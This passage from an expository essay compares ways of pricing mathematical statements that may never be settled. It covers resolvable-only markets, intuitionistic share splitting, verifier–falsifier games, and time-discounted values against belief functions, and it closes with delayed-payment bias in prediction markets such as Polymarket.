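Kosoy would exclude goals that depend on an endless search. Similarly, one could assign credences only to mathematical statements that a known procedure is sure to settle. The usual examples of logical uncertainty, such as distant digits of π, would pass this test. The Poincaré conjecture would have failed it in 1990, because nobody then knew a procedure that was sure to settle it.

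### Pricing only resolvable statements

The main argument for this restriction is that practical questions seem resolvable. As far as anyone knows, a computer with unlimited time could simulate any physical process. If so, whenever people fail to predict an event only because they lack a mathematical fact, some computation would supply that fact.

Secret codes are a good test case. An eavesdropper with an encrypted message can in principle try every key. The designer of the code might ask whether any efficient method can break it for keys of every length, and the usual axioms may not settle that. But it is enough for the designer to know whether any program up to a certain size can break the code in a reasonable time for the key lengths people actually use. There are finitely many such programs, so testing them all would settle this narrower question, though it would take impractically long.

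Credences in the remaining statements also have two problems. First, nobody can settle a bet on such a statement without a procedure for checking the answer. Second, coherent credences can't respond to a kind of evidence that mathematicians routinely use. Someone who checks that another even number is the sum of two primes takes this as mild support for Goldbach's conjecture. But a coherent reasoner was already certain of that instance, so checking it doesn't change their credence in the conjecture.

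A logical inductor could follow the restriction by opening trade in a statement only after the prover has shown that the statement is resolvable. This would not by itself improve the remaining prices, but it might make it possible to guarantee good prices by a stated date, because the proof that nobody can calculate how long to wait for them relies on statements that might be independent. A resolvable statement is always settled by the day its procedure finishes, but by then nobody needs a market to learn the answer. A useful guarantee would have to apply much earlier, and the proposal doesn't supply one.

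The restriction would also have prevented trade in the Poincaré conjecture until Perelman proved it. A mathematician deciding in 1990 whether to work on it for ten years would have found no price. There could, however, have been a price for "the conjecture has a proof of at most a million lines", because one can check every proof of that length.

Discounted value is still defined under this restriction, for a similar reason. If a claim on φ pays daily, the instalment on day n depends only on whether the prover has proved φ by then, which one can check by running the prover for n days. Someone who refuses to assign φ a credence can still assign one to each instalment being paid, and add up the expected instalments to get V(φ).

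The main objection is that general statements help people answer particular ones. Suppose a program counts, one at a time, the ways to put a hundred objects in order, and we want the first digit of its output. The count is about 9.3 × 10^157, so the program will never finish in practice. Someone who knows that n objects have 1 × 2 × … × n orderings can multiply the numbers from 1 to 100 and see that the first digit is 9. This general theorem covers infinitely many cases, so no obvious procedure checks it, but a reasoner who can't think about it will do worse than one who can.

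One answer is that the reasoner only needs the theorem for a hundred objects, a case one could in principle settle by counting the orderings. The reasoner can also believe it before counting. A logical inductor's traders do something like this when they detect that statements of a certain form keep turning out to be true, and they don't need a price for the general claim.

People also often judge how likely a statement is to be true, and infer from this how likely it is to have a short proof. A trader could do the same in private, so that only the estimate about short proofs needs a price. The trader would still have to think about truth somehow, but a defender of the restriction can deny that this thinking has to involve a probability, since no bet would ever test it. This defence preserves the restriction as a rule about prices, but it doesn't explain the reasoning behind the prices, which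 is probably what a mathematician would most like to understand.

### When a statement and its negation are worth less than 1

Another option is to price every statement but drop the rule that the prices of φ and not φ must total 1. The usual argument for the rule is that breaking it gives traders a sure profit, but Demski points out in *Market Logic II* that this assumes the question is certain to be settled. If a ticket on φ costs 0.30 and a ticket on not φ costs 0.50, a trader can buy both for 0.80 and collect 1 when somebody settles the question. If nobody ever does, the trader loses the 0.80.

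Logical induction avoids this problem by counting φ and not φ together as worth 1 before anyone settles the question. Pallavi Sudhir writes in *Betting on what is un-falsifiable and un-verifiable* (2023) that the market maker will always exchange the pair for $1, even when φ is independent.

#### Splitting shares

*Logical Share Splitting* describes a market for proofs that does not have to follow the rule. A trader can swap a share in one statement for a share in another by proving to the market that the two are equivalent. A share in a theorem is therefore worth $1 to anyone who can prove it. A sponsor who wants a statement proved can pay the market to issue shares in it, which gives traders a reason to look for a proof.

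Traders can also swap a share in A and a share in B for a share in "A and B" and a share in "A or B", or the other way round. This rule comes from the law that P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B). Each pair of shares is worth $2 if A and B are both true, $1 if only one is true, and nothing if neither is.

The rule causes trouble when the sponsor would be equally happy with a proof or a refutation and issues shares in both A and not A. Anyone who holds one of each can split them into two new shares:

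1. a share in "A and not A", which is a contradiction and worth nothing;
2. a share in "A or not A", which is a theorem of classical logic and therefore worth $1.

The holder can collect the dollar without learning anything about A. If the sponsor sells the pair for $0.80, traders will buy it and cash it in at once. If the sponsor charges $1, someone who buys the pair and then spends a year finding a proof only gets the dollar back. A prover can still profit when traders are unsure about A, by buying the right share at $0.50, but gains little when everybody already believes A and nobody has proved it.

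The essay's solution is to use intuitionistic logic, in which a proof of "A or B" has to contain a proof of A or a proof of B. So "A or not A" is not a theorem until somebody proves or refutes A. The sponsor can sell the pair for $0.80 and loses $0.20 only if somebody settles A, which is what the sponsor wanted to pay for.

The splitting rule still works. Each of A and B may be provable, refutable or neither, and in all nine cases the shares are worth the same before and after the swap. But another rule of classical probability is unsafe. It would let traders swap shares in "not A" and B for shares in "not A and B" and "A implies B". If B is A, this turns shares in "not A" and A into shares in a contradiction and "A implies A". Anyone can prove "A implies A", so traders could again get a free dollar.

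Traders who each know part of a proof can still share the reward. Suppose B trades at $0.80, Bob can prove that A implies B, and Alice can prove A.

1. Bob buys a share in B for $0.80.
2. He exchanges it for a share in "B, and either A or not A". This is a stronger statement, so he can't reverse the exchange.
3. He splits this share into one in "A and B" and one in "B and not A". The splitting rule needs a second share to start from, and he uses one in a contradiction, which costs nothing.
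4. His proof shows that "A and B" is equivalent to A, so he now has a share in A. He sells it to Alice for $0.90.
5. Alice proves A and collects $1.

Each of them gains $0.10, and Alice never has to know that Bob was interested in B. One reader pointed out that Bob could have exchanged B for A directly, since A is the stronger statement. The longer route also gives him a share in "B and not A", which is useful if he isn't sure about A.

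In this market, the prices of A and not A can total anything from $0 to $1. The total can't stay above $1, because traders can always exchange $1 for one share of each and sell them. If traders know that A is independent, both shares should be worth nothing, because nobody will ever redeem them. V(A) and V(not A) are also 0 in that case, because they too depend on a proof.

But a low total is hard to interpret. Shares in A and not A might cost $0.60 together because traders suspect that A is independent, or because they expect a proof to take a lot of work. To infer a degree of belief from these prices, one would have to separate these two reasons, much as one has to correct a discounted price for the delay.

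Intuitionistic logic also makes some proofs worthless to their owners. Mathematicians often prove A by deriving a contradiction from not A, but intuitionistically this proves only the weaker statement "not not A". The loss is limited, because Peano arithmetic and its intuitionistic counterpart prove exactly the same statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that …" when a computer can check the condition for any given x and y.

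Another reader suggested keeping classical logic but issuing shares in "A is provable" and "not A is provable". Traders couldn't cancel these against each other, because logic doesn't guarantee that either is true. The suggestion is closer to what V(φ) measures, but the essay's author expected it to be complicated to implement and use.

#### A market without a built-in logic

In *Market Logic I*, Demski argues that logical induction gives no independent support to classical probability, because Garrabrant and colleagues built classical logic into the market. He reports that Sam Eisenstat has an unpublished version based on intuitionistic logic. Its prices for φ and not φ need not add up to 1, but conditioning on the law that every statement is either true or false recovers classical probabilities.

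Demski then asks what logic would emerge from a market that did not presuppose one. His traders can buy goods of any kind, as long as each good's price stays between 0 and 1. A market maker offers any contract it can offer without risk. One good implies another if a trader can always exchange the first for the second without risking a loss. For example, a ticket that pays if it rains tomorrow is at least as good as one that pays only if it rains tomorrow after a cloudy morning.

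The negation of a good G is a contract to sell it short, together with $1 as security, so it is worth 1 minus the price of G. Demski finds two versions each of "or" and "and":

| Contract | Value | Value if G costs 0.30 and H is not G |
|---|---|---|
| G or H | The higher of the two prices | 0.70 |
| G and H | The lower of the two prices | 0.30 |
| G or H, added together | The sum of the prices, up to a maximum of 1 | 1 |
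| G and H, added together | The sum of the prices minus 1, but at least 0 | 0 |

These are the operations of a logic that the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz developed in the 1920s. The prices of a good and its negation always total 1 here, unlike those of A and not A in the intuitionistic market. But the contract for whichever of the two has the higher price is worth between 0.50 and 1, and it reaches 1 only when the price of G is 0 or 1.

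Demski tentatively recommends this logic for ideas that nobody has made precise yet. In *Market Truth*, he restores classical logic for arithmetic by giving unlimited money to a trader that enforces it along with the theorems of Peano arithmetic. The new logic would therefore make little difference to the robot with its prime number.

He also considers defining truth as the price at which the market settles in the long run. He doubts this definition, because even endless rational deliberation could end in a mistake. It would also give every good on the market a truth value, and he would like nonsense to have none.

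### Betting on a game

A bet on whether a statement will be proved depends on the prover, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh want a bet that depends on whether the statement is true instead. Verifiable and falsifiable statements are easy to bet on, but statements that combine "some" and "every" are harder.

#### Why a growing window fails

The statement "some whole number x is at least as large as every whole number y" is false, since x + 1 is larger than x. One might try to bet on such statements in stages. On day t, the market pays the holder if the statement is true when only numbers up to t are considered. This works for a falsifiable statement, because the payments stop once the numbers up to t include a counterexample.

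It fails for the statement about x and y. Among the numbers up to t, t is the largest, so the holder gets paid every day. If each payment is 1 − γ, a claim on this false statement is worth 1, as much as a claim on a falsifiable statement that nobody can refute.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh picture the statement "some x is at least as large as every y" as an infinite grid with a column for each x, where the square at height y is black if x is at least y. The statement is true if some column is black all the way up. Every column eventually turns white, so the statement is false, but in every square window at the corner of the grid, the right-hand column is entirely black.

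Changing the shape of the window doesn't solve the problem. If the market compares x up to t with y up to t², it pays nothing on this statement from day 2 onward. But it pays every day on "the square of some x is at least as large as every y", which is also false.

#### No computable payoff can track truth

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that every scheme of this general kind fails. Suppose a program calculated a payoff for each statement on each day, so that the payoffs approached 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. "The payoffs for φ approach 1" is a statement of arithmetic, because it means that for every margin there is a day after which all payoffs are within that margin of 1. This statement would hold exactly when φ was true, so it would define arithmetical truth in the language of arithmetic. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no such definition exists.

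We can see why by using Gödel's method of self-reference to build a statement L that is equivalent to "the payoffs for L do not approach 1".

1. If L is true, its payoffs do not approach 1. But the program makes the payoffs of every true statement approach 1.
2. If L is false, its payoffs do approach 1. But the program makes the payoffs of every false statement approach 0.

Both cases are impossible, so no such program exists. The same reasoning also excludes scoring rules, which would give a forecaster who announces probability p scores that approach log p if the statement is true and log(1 − p) if it is false.

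The lemma in the paper applies to markets that cover all statements with up to four alternating layers of "some" and "every". A small change to L gives a stronger result. Let L be "from some day on, the payoff for L is never above 1/2". If L is true, its payoffs approach 1, so they eventually stay above 1/2, which makes L false. If L is false, its payoffs approach 0, so from some day on they are never above 1/2, which makes L true. This L has only two layers, "some day" and "every later day", like the statement about x and y. So the problem already arises at the first level above verifiable and falsifiable statements.

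#### The verifier and the falsifier

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh instead adapt a game that the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka used to explain the meaning of "some" and "every". A verifier defends the statement and a falsifier attacks it.

1. If the statement begins with "there is an x such that", the verifier chooses a finite set of numbers. The game continues with the claim that at least one of them works.
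2. If it begins with "for every x", the falsifier chooses a finite set of numbers. The game continues with the claim that all of them work.
3. When only a claim that a computer can check is left, the verifier wins $1 if it is true and the falsifier wins $1 if it is false.

In Hintikka's version, each player chooses a single number. Letting players choose a finite set of numbers instead helps a player who can prove that one of two numbers works but doesn't know which.

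In the game for "some x is at least as large as every y", the verifier might choose 5 and 100. The falsifier answers with 101 and wins. The verifier must choose x before the falsifier chooses y, whereas in the growing window the largest x was always at least as large as the largest y.

The verifier does better with "for every x there is a prime larger than x". If the falsifier chooses 1,000, the verifier can try 1,001, 1,002 and so on until reaching the prime 1,009. This search always succeeds because there are infinitely many primes.

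The price of a statement is what traders will pay to play as its verifier. The market matches a trader who buys φ at price p with one who buys not φ at 1 − p, and the winner of their game takes the combined dollar. As in logical induction, the traders are efficient programs with limited money, and a program that plays badly loses its influence on prices.

Programs can pass for a day or more if they need time to compute a move. They can also play different moves with different shares in the same statement. Each program submits how much of a statement it would buy or sell at every price for that statement, so the market can find a price that matches the orders without using the fixed-point theorem that logical induction needs.

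This market needs only the results of finite computations, or of observations if the statement is about the outside world, and has no prover. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh see this as an advantage over logical induction, where somebody has to choose a formal theory in advance. They would rather trust a theory because traders who use it make money. They also object that logical induction doesn't use the link between "some x has property P" and the statements about each particular x.

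#### What the prices converge to

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call a statement constructively true if some computable strategy for the verifier beats every computable strategy for the falsifier. Their main theorem is that the price of every constructively true statement approaches 1.

Suppose the price of such a statement kept returning to 0.90. A trader with the winning strategy could buy a share each time and gain 0.10 by winning the game, so its total profit would grow without limit. But the market maker takes equal numbers of shares on both sides and copies the traders' moves, so it wins exactly as many games as it loses. The traders as a group can't make money from it, so none of them can keep profiting this way forever.

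For the same reason, the price of a constructively false statement approaches 0. All other prices converge too, but the theorem doesn't determine their limits.

The consistency of Peano arithmetic should be easy to defend in this game, if it is true. The falsifier has to choose a finite set of derivations, and none of them will contain a contradiction. The methods therefore treat this statement very differently, even if they all agree that Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute it:

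| Method | "Peano arithmetic is consistent" | "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" |
|---|---|---|
| Price only resolvable statements | No price | No price |
| Intuitionistic shares, if traders know the statement is independent | 0 | 0 |
| Logical induction, in the limit | Between 0 and 1 | 1 minus the other price |
| Verification game, in the limit | 1 | 0 |

The example also shows a problem with the game. A trader who has bet on inconsistency can pass for ever, as if still looking for a contradiction. The rules set no deadline, and the trader who bet on consistency gets nothing until the opponent moves. The proof that the price approaches 1 seems to depend on the opponent eventually moving. A deadline would force a move, but a trader with a slow winning strategy could then run out of time, and the price would again depend on how long a search takes.

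Some true statements are not constructively true. One example is that every program has a number s such that the program either halts within s steps or never halts. This is obviously true, but to be sure of winning, the verifier would have to calculate a suitable s for any program the falsifier chose, and no computable strategy can do that. The falsifier has no winning strategy either, because a verifier who happens to choose a large enough s will win. So the price converges to some limit, but the theorem gives no information about it.

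These limits can't all be ordinary probabilities. In standard probability theory, the probability that some x has property P is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that some x up to n has property P. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh note that a market whose prices always obeyed this law would contradict their lemma.

They also warn that good moves may take more computation for one side than for the other, and that traders will pay less for the side that needs more. The price would then reflect both the chance of winning and the computation needed to play. They suggest selling the programs that choose the moves in a separate market, so that one can add their price back to the estimate.

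### Caring about something that may never be settled

An agent may care about such a statement for its own sake, like Demski's agent that only wants somebody to press a button someday. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Demski uses a similar example to criticise a common view of rational agents. On this view, a utility function assigns a number to each complete history of the world, and a program can calculate that number to any desired precision.

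In his example, pressing the button is worth 10 on any day, and never pressing it is worth −10. We can write a history as a string with one digit per day, 1 if someone presses the button and 0 if nobody does. A program can read the string and return 10 when it finds a 1. But if every digit is 0, the program has to keep reading forever, because the next digit might be a 1.

A computable utility function must therefore give very little weight to the distant future. Discounting has this effect, so a button worth γ^t if someone presses it on day t, and nothing if nobody ever does, would cause no difficulty.

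Demski prefers to assign utilities to events, following work by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker in the 1960s. An event is anything the agent can think about, such as "somebody presses the button someday". The agent doesn't need to evaluate complete histories, and the theory doesn't require such histories to exist. The values only have to be consistent with each other. If an event can happen in two mutually exclusive ways, its value must be the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities.

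Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that nobody ever presses the button. It gives a 45 per cent chance to day 1, half of that to day 2, half of that again to day 3, and so on. At first, the expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. If nobody presses the button in the first three days, the chance that anybody ever will falls to about 53 per cent and the expected utility to about 0.6. After five days without a press, the expected utility is about −5.6. The agent can calculate all these numbers without knowing whether anybody will press the button. If it can press the button itself, it should do so immediately and get a utility of 10.

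Kosoy objects that this depends on a convenient choice of probabilities. Suppose someone picks a random program by tossing coins, and the button gets pressed on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. This process is easy to simulate day by day, but the probability that the button ever gets pressed is Chaitin's constant, which no program can calculate to arbitrary precision. So an agent with these beliefs could not calculate the expected utility, even though it assigns utilities to events.

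Kosoy also notes that there may be no best plan for goals like this one. For example, if pressing the button on day t were worth 10 − 1/t, waiting one more day would always be slightly better, but never pressing it would be the worst choice. She finds such utility functions strange and would rather understand the computable ones first.

Demski replied that he wants to include as many rational preferences as possible, to avoid ruling out any that humans have. When there is no best plan, he would accept a limit on how much an agent loses through its mistakes. He also proposed a version based on logical induction, which handles the simple button example. But he conceded that an agent with something to gain from waiting could put off pressing the button forever, while always expecting to press it later. Logical induction does not guarantee correct beliefs about whether the delay will ever end.

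In the comments on Demski's essay, a reader called orthonormal offered a simpler example. You are about to see the code of a machine that is already running, and you gain 2 units of utility if it ever halts. Orthonormal argued that requiring a computable utility is too strict here, and that a logical inductor could provide a series of estimates instead. The estimates would eventually reach the right value for every program that halts, and would still converge to something for every other program.

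Alex Mennen, another commenter, asked what the weaker requirement would be. A program could produce increasing lower bounds on the utility, raising the bound to 2 if the machine halts. But if halting is bad, the estimate has to fall instead. To cover both cases, one could require only that the estimates converge, however long that takes. Mennen wasn't convinced that one should accept such utility functions.

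They also disagreed about which part of the problem is hard. Orthonormal thought the hard part was predicting the outcome, since judging an outcome is usually easy. For example, a Go player can tell who has won a finished game but often can't find the move that preserves a winning position. Mennen thought getting from a program to its outcome should count as computable, because running programs is all a computer does. If a program never halts, longer and longer runs give partial information about its outcome.

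Mennen agreed that at least one of the two steps must be uncomputable if the agent is to value every program by its behaviour alone. Any computable way of doing this would give all programs the same value. But he asked why anyone would want to assign utilities to programs.

An agent deciding whether to pay for orthonormal's machine would also want to know when its estimate is good enough. If the 2 units are discounted for delay, it could stop simulating after a fixed number of steps, but if they keep their full value however late they come, no fixed number is enough.

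## Whether discounted values obey the laws of probability

Discounting makes a value easy to estimate, but the result may not be a probability. Suppose a reasoner gives φ a credence of 1/2 and knows how long each answer would take. If φ is true, the prover will prove it on day 10. If φ is false, the prover will refute it on day 100. With γ = 0.99, the two claims are worth

V(φ) = 1/2 × 0.99^10 = 0.452

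V(not φ) = 1/2 × 0.99^100 = 0.183.

The reasoner considers the two answers equally likely, yet one claim is worth more than twice as much as the other. The values also add up to 0.635, whereas the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. No published work seems to test V(φ) in this way, so the calculations here are original, but they use only the definition of V(φ).

A trader who buys both claims for 0.635 is certain to collect 1 eventually, which is a free profit if the trader doesn't mind waiting. With a discount factor of 0.99, the purchase is a fair gamble on the payment date. A payment on day 10 is worth 0.904 today, so the trader gains 0.269, while a payment on day 100 is worth 0.366, so the trader loses 0.269. De Finetti's betting argument gives no reason to reject these values once the bookie and the gambler both discount for the delay.

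### When the sum law holds

Share splitting relies on another law of probability, P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B). Suppose the prover proves "A and B" as soon as it has proved both parts, and "A or B" as soon as it has proved one of them. If it proves A on day 10 and B on day 100, the claims on A and B pay on days 10 and 100. The claims on "A or B" and "A and B" pay on the same two days, so each pair is worth 0.904 + 0.366 = 1.270. The payment dates match in the same way whatever the two proof dates are, even if one of the proofs never comes. Averaging over the possible dates gives

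V(A) + V(B) = V(A and B) + V(A or B).

The law fails when the prover proves a disjunction before either of its parts. In classical logic, the prover can prove "φ or not φ" without any information about φ, so it can list the statement on day 0, giving it a value of 1. "φ and not φ" is worth 0 if the theory is consistent. The right-hand side is then 1, while the left-hand side is still 0.635. Markets based on intuitionistic logic avoid this case.

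Suppose the robot's prover needs a hundred days to find the trillionth prime, but only one day to prove that its last digit is 1, 3, 7 or 9. A claim on each digit is worth 1/4 × 0.366, or 0.092, and the four together are worth 0.366, but a single claim on the disjunction is worth 0.99. Someone who saw only the four separate values couldn't tell that the robot had already ruled out every other digit.

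### The probability of a proof in time

If the discount stands for a clock that may stop on any day, the prover in the first example proves φ in time with probability 0.452, refutes it in time with probability 0.183, and runs out of time with probability 0.365. These probabilities add up to 1. The mistake is to treat "no proof in time", which has probability 0.548, as "a refutation in time".

Discounted values therefore obey the laws of probability when read as the probability that a statement is proved before the clock stops, but not when read as the probability that it is true. The statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a theory of belief functions, which behave in the same way. The computer scientist Judea Pearl interprets them as "probabilities of provability" in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990). On this reading, one starts with several sets of axioms whose probabilities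 sum to 1. The belief in a statement is the total probability of the sets from which it follows. If neither a statement nor its negation follows from any of the sets, both have a belief of 0.

For V(φ), the sets are the lists of theorems that the prover might have when the clock stops. The list contains φ with probability 0.452, "not φ" with probability 0.183 and neither with probability 0.365. "φ or not φ" follows from all three lists, so its belief is 1. In general, belief functions replace the sum law with an inequality:

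V(A or B) ≥ V(A) + V(B) − V(A and B).

Belief functions also have a betting argument. As Flaminio, Godo and Hosni explain in *Coherence in the aggregate* (2015), Jaffray changed de Finetti's game so that a bet on a statement pays only if the statement follows from what the players have learned by the time they settle up. He proved that the bookmaker avoids a sure loss in this game exactly when the prices extend to a belief function. A gambler who buys both φ and "not φ" for a total of 0.635 is not guaranteed a profit, because both bets lose if neither statement has been decided when the players settle up.

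The theory pairs each belief with an upper value called plausibility, which is 1 minus the belief in the negation. In the example, φ has a belief of 0.452 and a plausibility of 0.817. If the prover proves only truths, a reasoner's credence in φ must lie between the two, as 0.5 does here. The plausibility is also what one would pay for daily instalments that continue until the prover refutes φ. For a statement known to be independent, the range runs from 0 to 1, so it does not constrain the credence.

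#### Consequences that arrive late

The comparison so far assumes that the prover lists simple consequences at once. Suppose instead that it proves A on day 10 but doesn't list "A or B" until day 11. The claim on A is then worth 0.904, and the claim on "A or B" only 0.895. This breaks the rule that a consequence must be at least as probable as its premise. Belief functions obey the same rule, so these values don't form a belief function either.

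A trader who sold the claim on A and bought the claim on "A or B" would gain 0.009 up front, but would owe 1 on day 10 and collect 1 only on day 11. Covering that one-day gap costs 0.009 in today's money, which cancels the gain.

One could instead count a statement as proved as soon as it follows from the theorems on the list by the logic of "and", "or" and "not" alone. V then satisfies the inequality, and no consequence of this kind is worth less than its premise. Without some such limit on what counts as following, every theorem would be worth 1 on day 0.

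Even this can be too much work when there are many sentences. *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (2022) limits how deeply an agent reasons and identifies conditions under which a series of such limited belief functions approximates a probability. Some further restrictions make the reasoning tractable, meaning roughly that the time it takes doesn't increase too quickly as the problem grows.

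### Paying the stake on the day of resolution

V(φ) is low partly because the buyer pays today and may wait a long time for the prize. An obvious repair is to agree on a price p today but exchange no money until the prover settles φ. On that day, the buyer pays p and receives 1 if the prover has proved φ. Let τ now be the day of resolution, whichever way the answer goes. The bet is fair if the buyer's expected discounted gain is zero, which gives

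p = E[γ^τ; φ proved] / E[γ^τ; φ proved or refuted].

The words after each semicolon specify which cases count towards the average. In the example, p is 0.452/0.635, or 0.712. The same calculation gives "not φ" a value of 0.288, so the two values add up to 1.

But the reasoner's credence is still 0.5. The price is higher because a buyer who wins receives 0.288 on day 10, while a buyer who loses pays 0.712 on day 100, and both amounts are worth 0.261 today. The repair has removed the shortfall but left a bias towards whichever answer would come sooner.

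The size of the bias depends on the difference between the two waits. Fair odds on φ would be 1 to 1, but the price corresponds to odds of about 2.47 to 1 (0.904/0.366). If both waits were a thousand days longer, the price would be the same. Someone who knew the two dates could divide the odds by 2.47 to recover the credence. For an open conjecture, one would have to estimate how long a proof would take if the conjecture were true and how long a refutation would take if it were false.

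The bias is worst when only one answer can ever be proved. Suppose someone buys a bet that the decimals of π contain a thousand sevens in a row, and the theory could not refute that statement even if it were false. The bet is settled only if a search finds the sevens, in which case the buyer wins. Its fair price is therefore 1, even for someone who thinks the sevens almost certainly don't exist.

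For a statement known to be independent, the numerator and denominator are both 0. No money changes hands, so every price is equally fair and uninformative. A reasoner who only suspects independence gets a definite price, but the suspicion doesn't affect it. If there were a 1 per cent chance of a proof on day 10, a 1 per cent chance of a refutation on day 100, and a 98 per cent chance of neither, the price would still be 0.712.

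#### Several statements at once

The repaired prices can also break the laws of probability when statements resolve on different days. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C is true, with credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The prover decides A on day 10. If A is false, the prover takes until day 100 to decide between B and C.

The bet on A always comes due on day 10, so its price is 0.5. The bets on B and C come due on day 10 if A is true and on day 100 otherwise, which gives each a price of 0.144. The three prices add up to 0.788, so before discounting, a trader who buys all three bets makes 0.212 whichever statement is true. But if A is false, the trader has to pay 0.5 on day 10 and wait ninety days to get it back, so at a discount factor of 0.99 the expected profit is zero.

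The prices obey the laws of probability if all three bets pay out only after the prover has settled all three statements. The bet on A then costs 0.712 and the other two cost 0.144 each, for a total of 1. But the price of A is now further from the reasoner's credence than before.

### Bets with a fixed deadline

The bias disappears if the day of resolution doesn't depend on the answer. If it is always day T, then

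p = γ^T × P(φ) / γ^T = P(φ).

The discount cancels, so the price equals the credence, P(φ). If the buyer pays in advance, the ticket costs γ^T × P(φ), and anyone who knows γ and T can still recover the credence by dividing by γ^T.

Few conjectures come with such a date, but we can set one by betting instead on "The prover will prove φ by day 100", which is settled on day 100 even if φ is independent. In the first example, this bet costs 0.5. The prices of any set of bets with that deadline are coherent, because each is the probability of an ordinary event in the prover's record.

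Both payments have to come at the deadline, even when the proof arrives early. If the buyer collected on day 10 and the seller had to wait until day 100, the price would be 0.712 again.

Bets with different deadlines contain more information than V(φ). Together they give the probability of a proof by each day, and V(φ) is a weighted average of these probabilities, with weights 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on. The average doesn't determine the individual probabilities. A value of 0.452 could come from an even chance of a proof on day 10 or from the certainty of a proof on day 79.

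A price of 0.5 on the bet with the day-100 deadline is also not a credence in φ, because a reasoner might be nearly sure that φ is true but think a proof by day 100 is only 50% likely.

### Delayed payment in prediction markets

Betting markets on elections and other public events have the same problem, since traders' money is locked up until the market settles. In 2025, the betting site Polymarket offered a bet on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) reports that "No" cost around $0.96 for months. Read as a probability, this price implied a 4 per cent chance of the Second Coming. A buyer at $0.96 would earn about 4.2 per cent by waiting for settlement, and Bloomberg Law's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) put the return at 5.5 per cent for the year.

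The discount grows when traders have better uses for their money. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year* describes how, in June of an election year, Polymarket priced the Democrats' chance of winning Kentucky at 6.5 per cent when it was really about 1 per cent. Betting against them offered a fairly safe annualised return of 16 per cent, but traders passed it up to keep cash for other bets.

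These discounts are much smaller than one per cent a day. A price of $0.96 for a certain dollar in a year corresponds to a γ of about 0.9999 a day. At that rate, the bet settled at resolution in the first example would cost 0.503 instead of 0.712. A dollar paid on a proof certain to come in a century would still be worth less than 2 cents.

#### Why market prices move towards one half

V(φ) and V(not φ) both fall as the wait grows, but the prices of "Yes" and "No" in a market can't both become low if traders can always exchange one of each for $1. In *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, Page and Clemen (2013) model such a market, where each trader pays the price now and divides the later prize by a factor b greater than 1.

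Suppose b is 1.1, so the prize is worth only 1/1.1 today, and "Yes" costs 0.80. Buying "Yes" makes sense only for someone who thinks the event's probability is above 0.88, and buying "No" at 0.20 makes sense only for someone who thinks it is below 0.78. Traders with beliefs in between stay out. This range extends 0.08 above the price but only 0.02 below it, so for typical spreads of opinion more "Yes" buyers than "No" buyers drop out, and the price falls. At low prices the effect is reversed, so prices on distant events move towards one half.

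Page and Clemen tested this on more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets that lasted over a month. Prices were fairly accurate close to the deadline, but earlier on, likely events were underpriced and unlikely ones overpriced. Only traders with a low discount rate could profit from correcting these prices.

#### Removing the discount from prices

Gebele and Matthes tried to correct Polymarket's prices by treating each one as a probability multiplied by a discount for the time until settlement. They estimated the discount from contracts that had stayed at or above $0.90 for seven consecutive days and never reversed sharply afterwards. The highest prices at each length of time before settlement are roughly the price of a dollar that is sure to be paid. Dividing other prices by that figure should give the probability, as it would for a bet with a fixed deadline.

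Before the correction, contracts priced at $0.90 or more were underpriced by an extra 1.7 cents for every hundred days left until settlement. The correction reduced this extra underpricing by 48 to 88 per cent, depending on which of the highest prices were used. It also worked on events that were not used to estimate the discount.

The largest reduction is the least certain, because a steeper discount is more likely to include real doubt about the outcome. Leaving out contracts that later reversed could also exaggerate the original slope, since it removes cases where a high price turned out to be wrong. But even by the lowest estimate, delay accounts for almost half of the slope.

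This method would be harder to apply to mathematics. Gebele and Matthes use the actual settlement date in place of the date traders expected. That is reasonable for a question about the year 2025, but the settlement date of a conjecture may depend on whether the answer is yes or no. Dividing every price by one discount would then leave a bias like the one in the 0.712 example.

#### Releasing money early and paying interest

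Markets can also reduce the discount. If exactly one of three candidates can win, "No" tickets on the first two are together worth the same as $1 plus a "Yes" ticket on the third. Polymarket lets traders make this kind of exchange in some markets, so they get part of their money before settlement. If a certain dollar at settlement costs $0.96, Gebele and Matthes's formula gives an average price of about $0.994 for seven near-certain "No" tickets in a contest with eight candidates. Actual prices followed the same pattern, with near-certain tickets closer to $1 in contests with more candidates.

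There could be such a market for the robot's prime. The prover establishes early that the correct digit is 1, 3, 7 or 9, so the robot could exchange tickets against 1, 3 and 7 for $2 and a ticket on 9. It would get the $2 at once, and only the ticket on 9, which is still undecided, would be discounted.

Another method is to pay interest on open bets. Suppose the exchange pays 1.01 per cent of a ticket's current price each day, which offsets a discount factor of 0.99. In the first example, a ticket on φ would then cost 0.50, the sum of ten days' interest, worth 0.048 today, and an even chance of receiving 1 on day 10, worth 0.452. A ticket on "not φ" also costs 0.50, so the two prices add up to 1. Interest on that 1, from a bank that pays the same rate, covers the interest on both tickets. Unlike the repair that moves the stake, this one recovers the credence even though the two answers would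 come on different days.

Interest doesn't help with independent statements, which can be neither proved nor disproved. A ticket priced at 0.30 would earn interest for ever, and that interest is worth exactly 0.30 today. The same is true of any other price, so the interest is consistent with whatever price traders start with.

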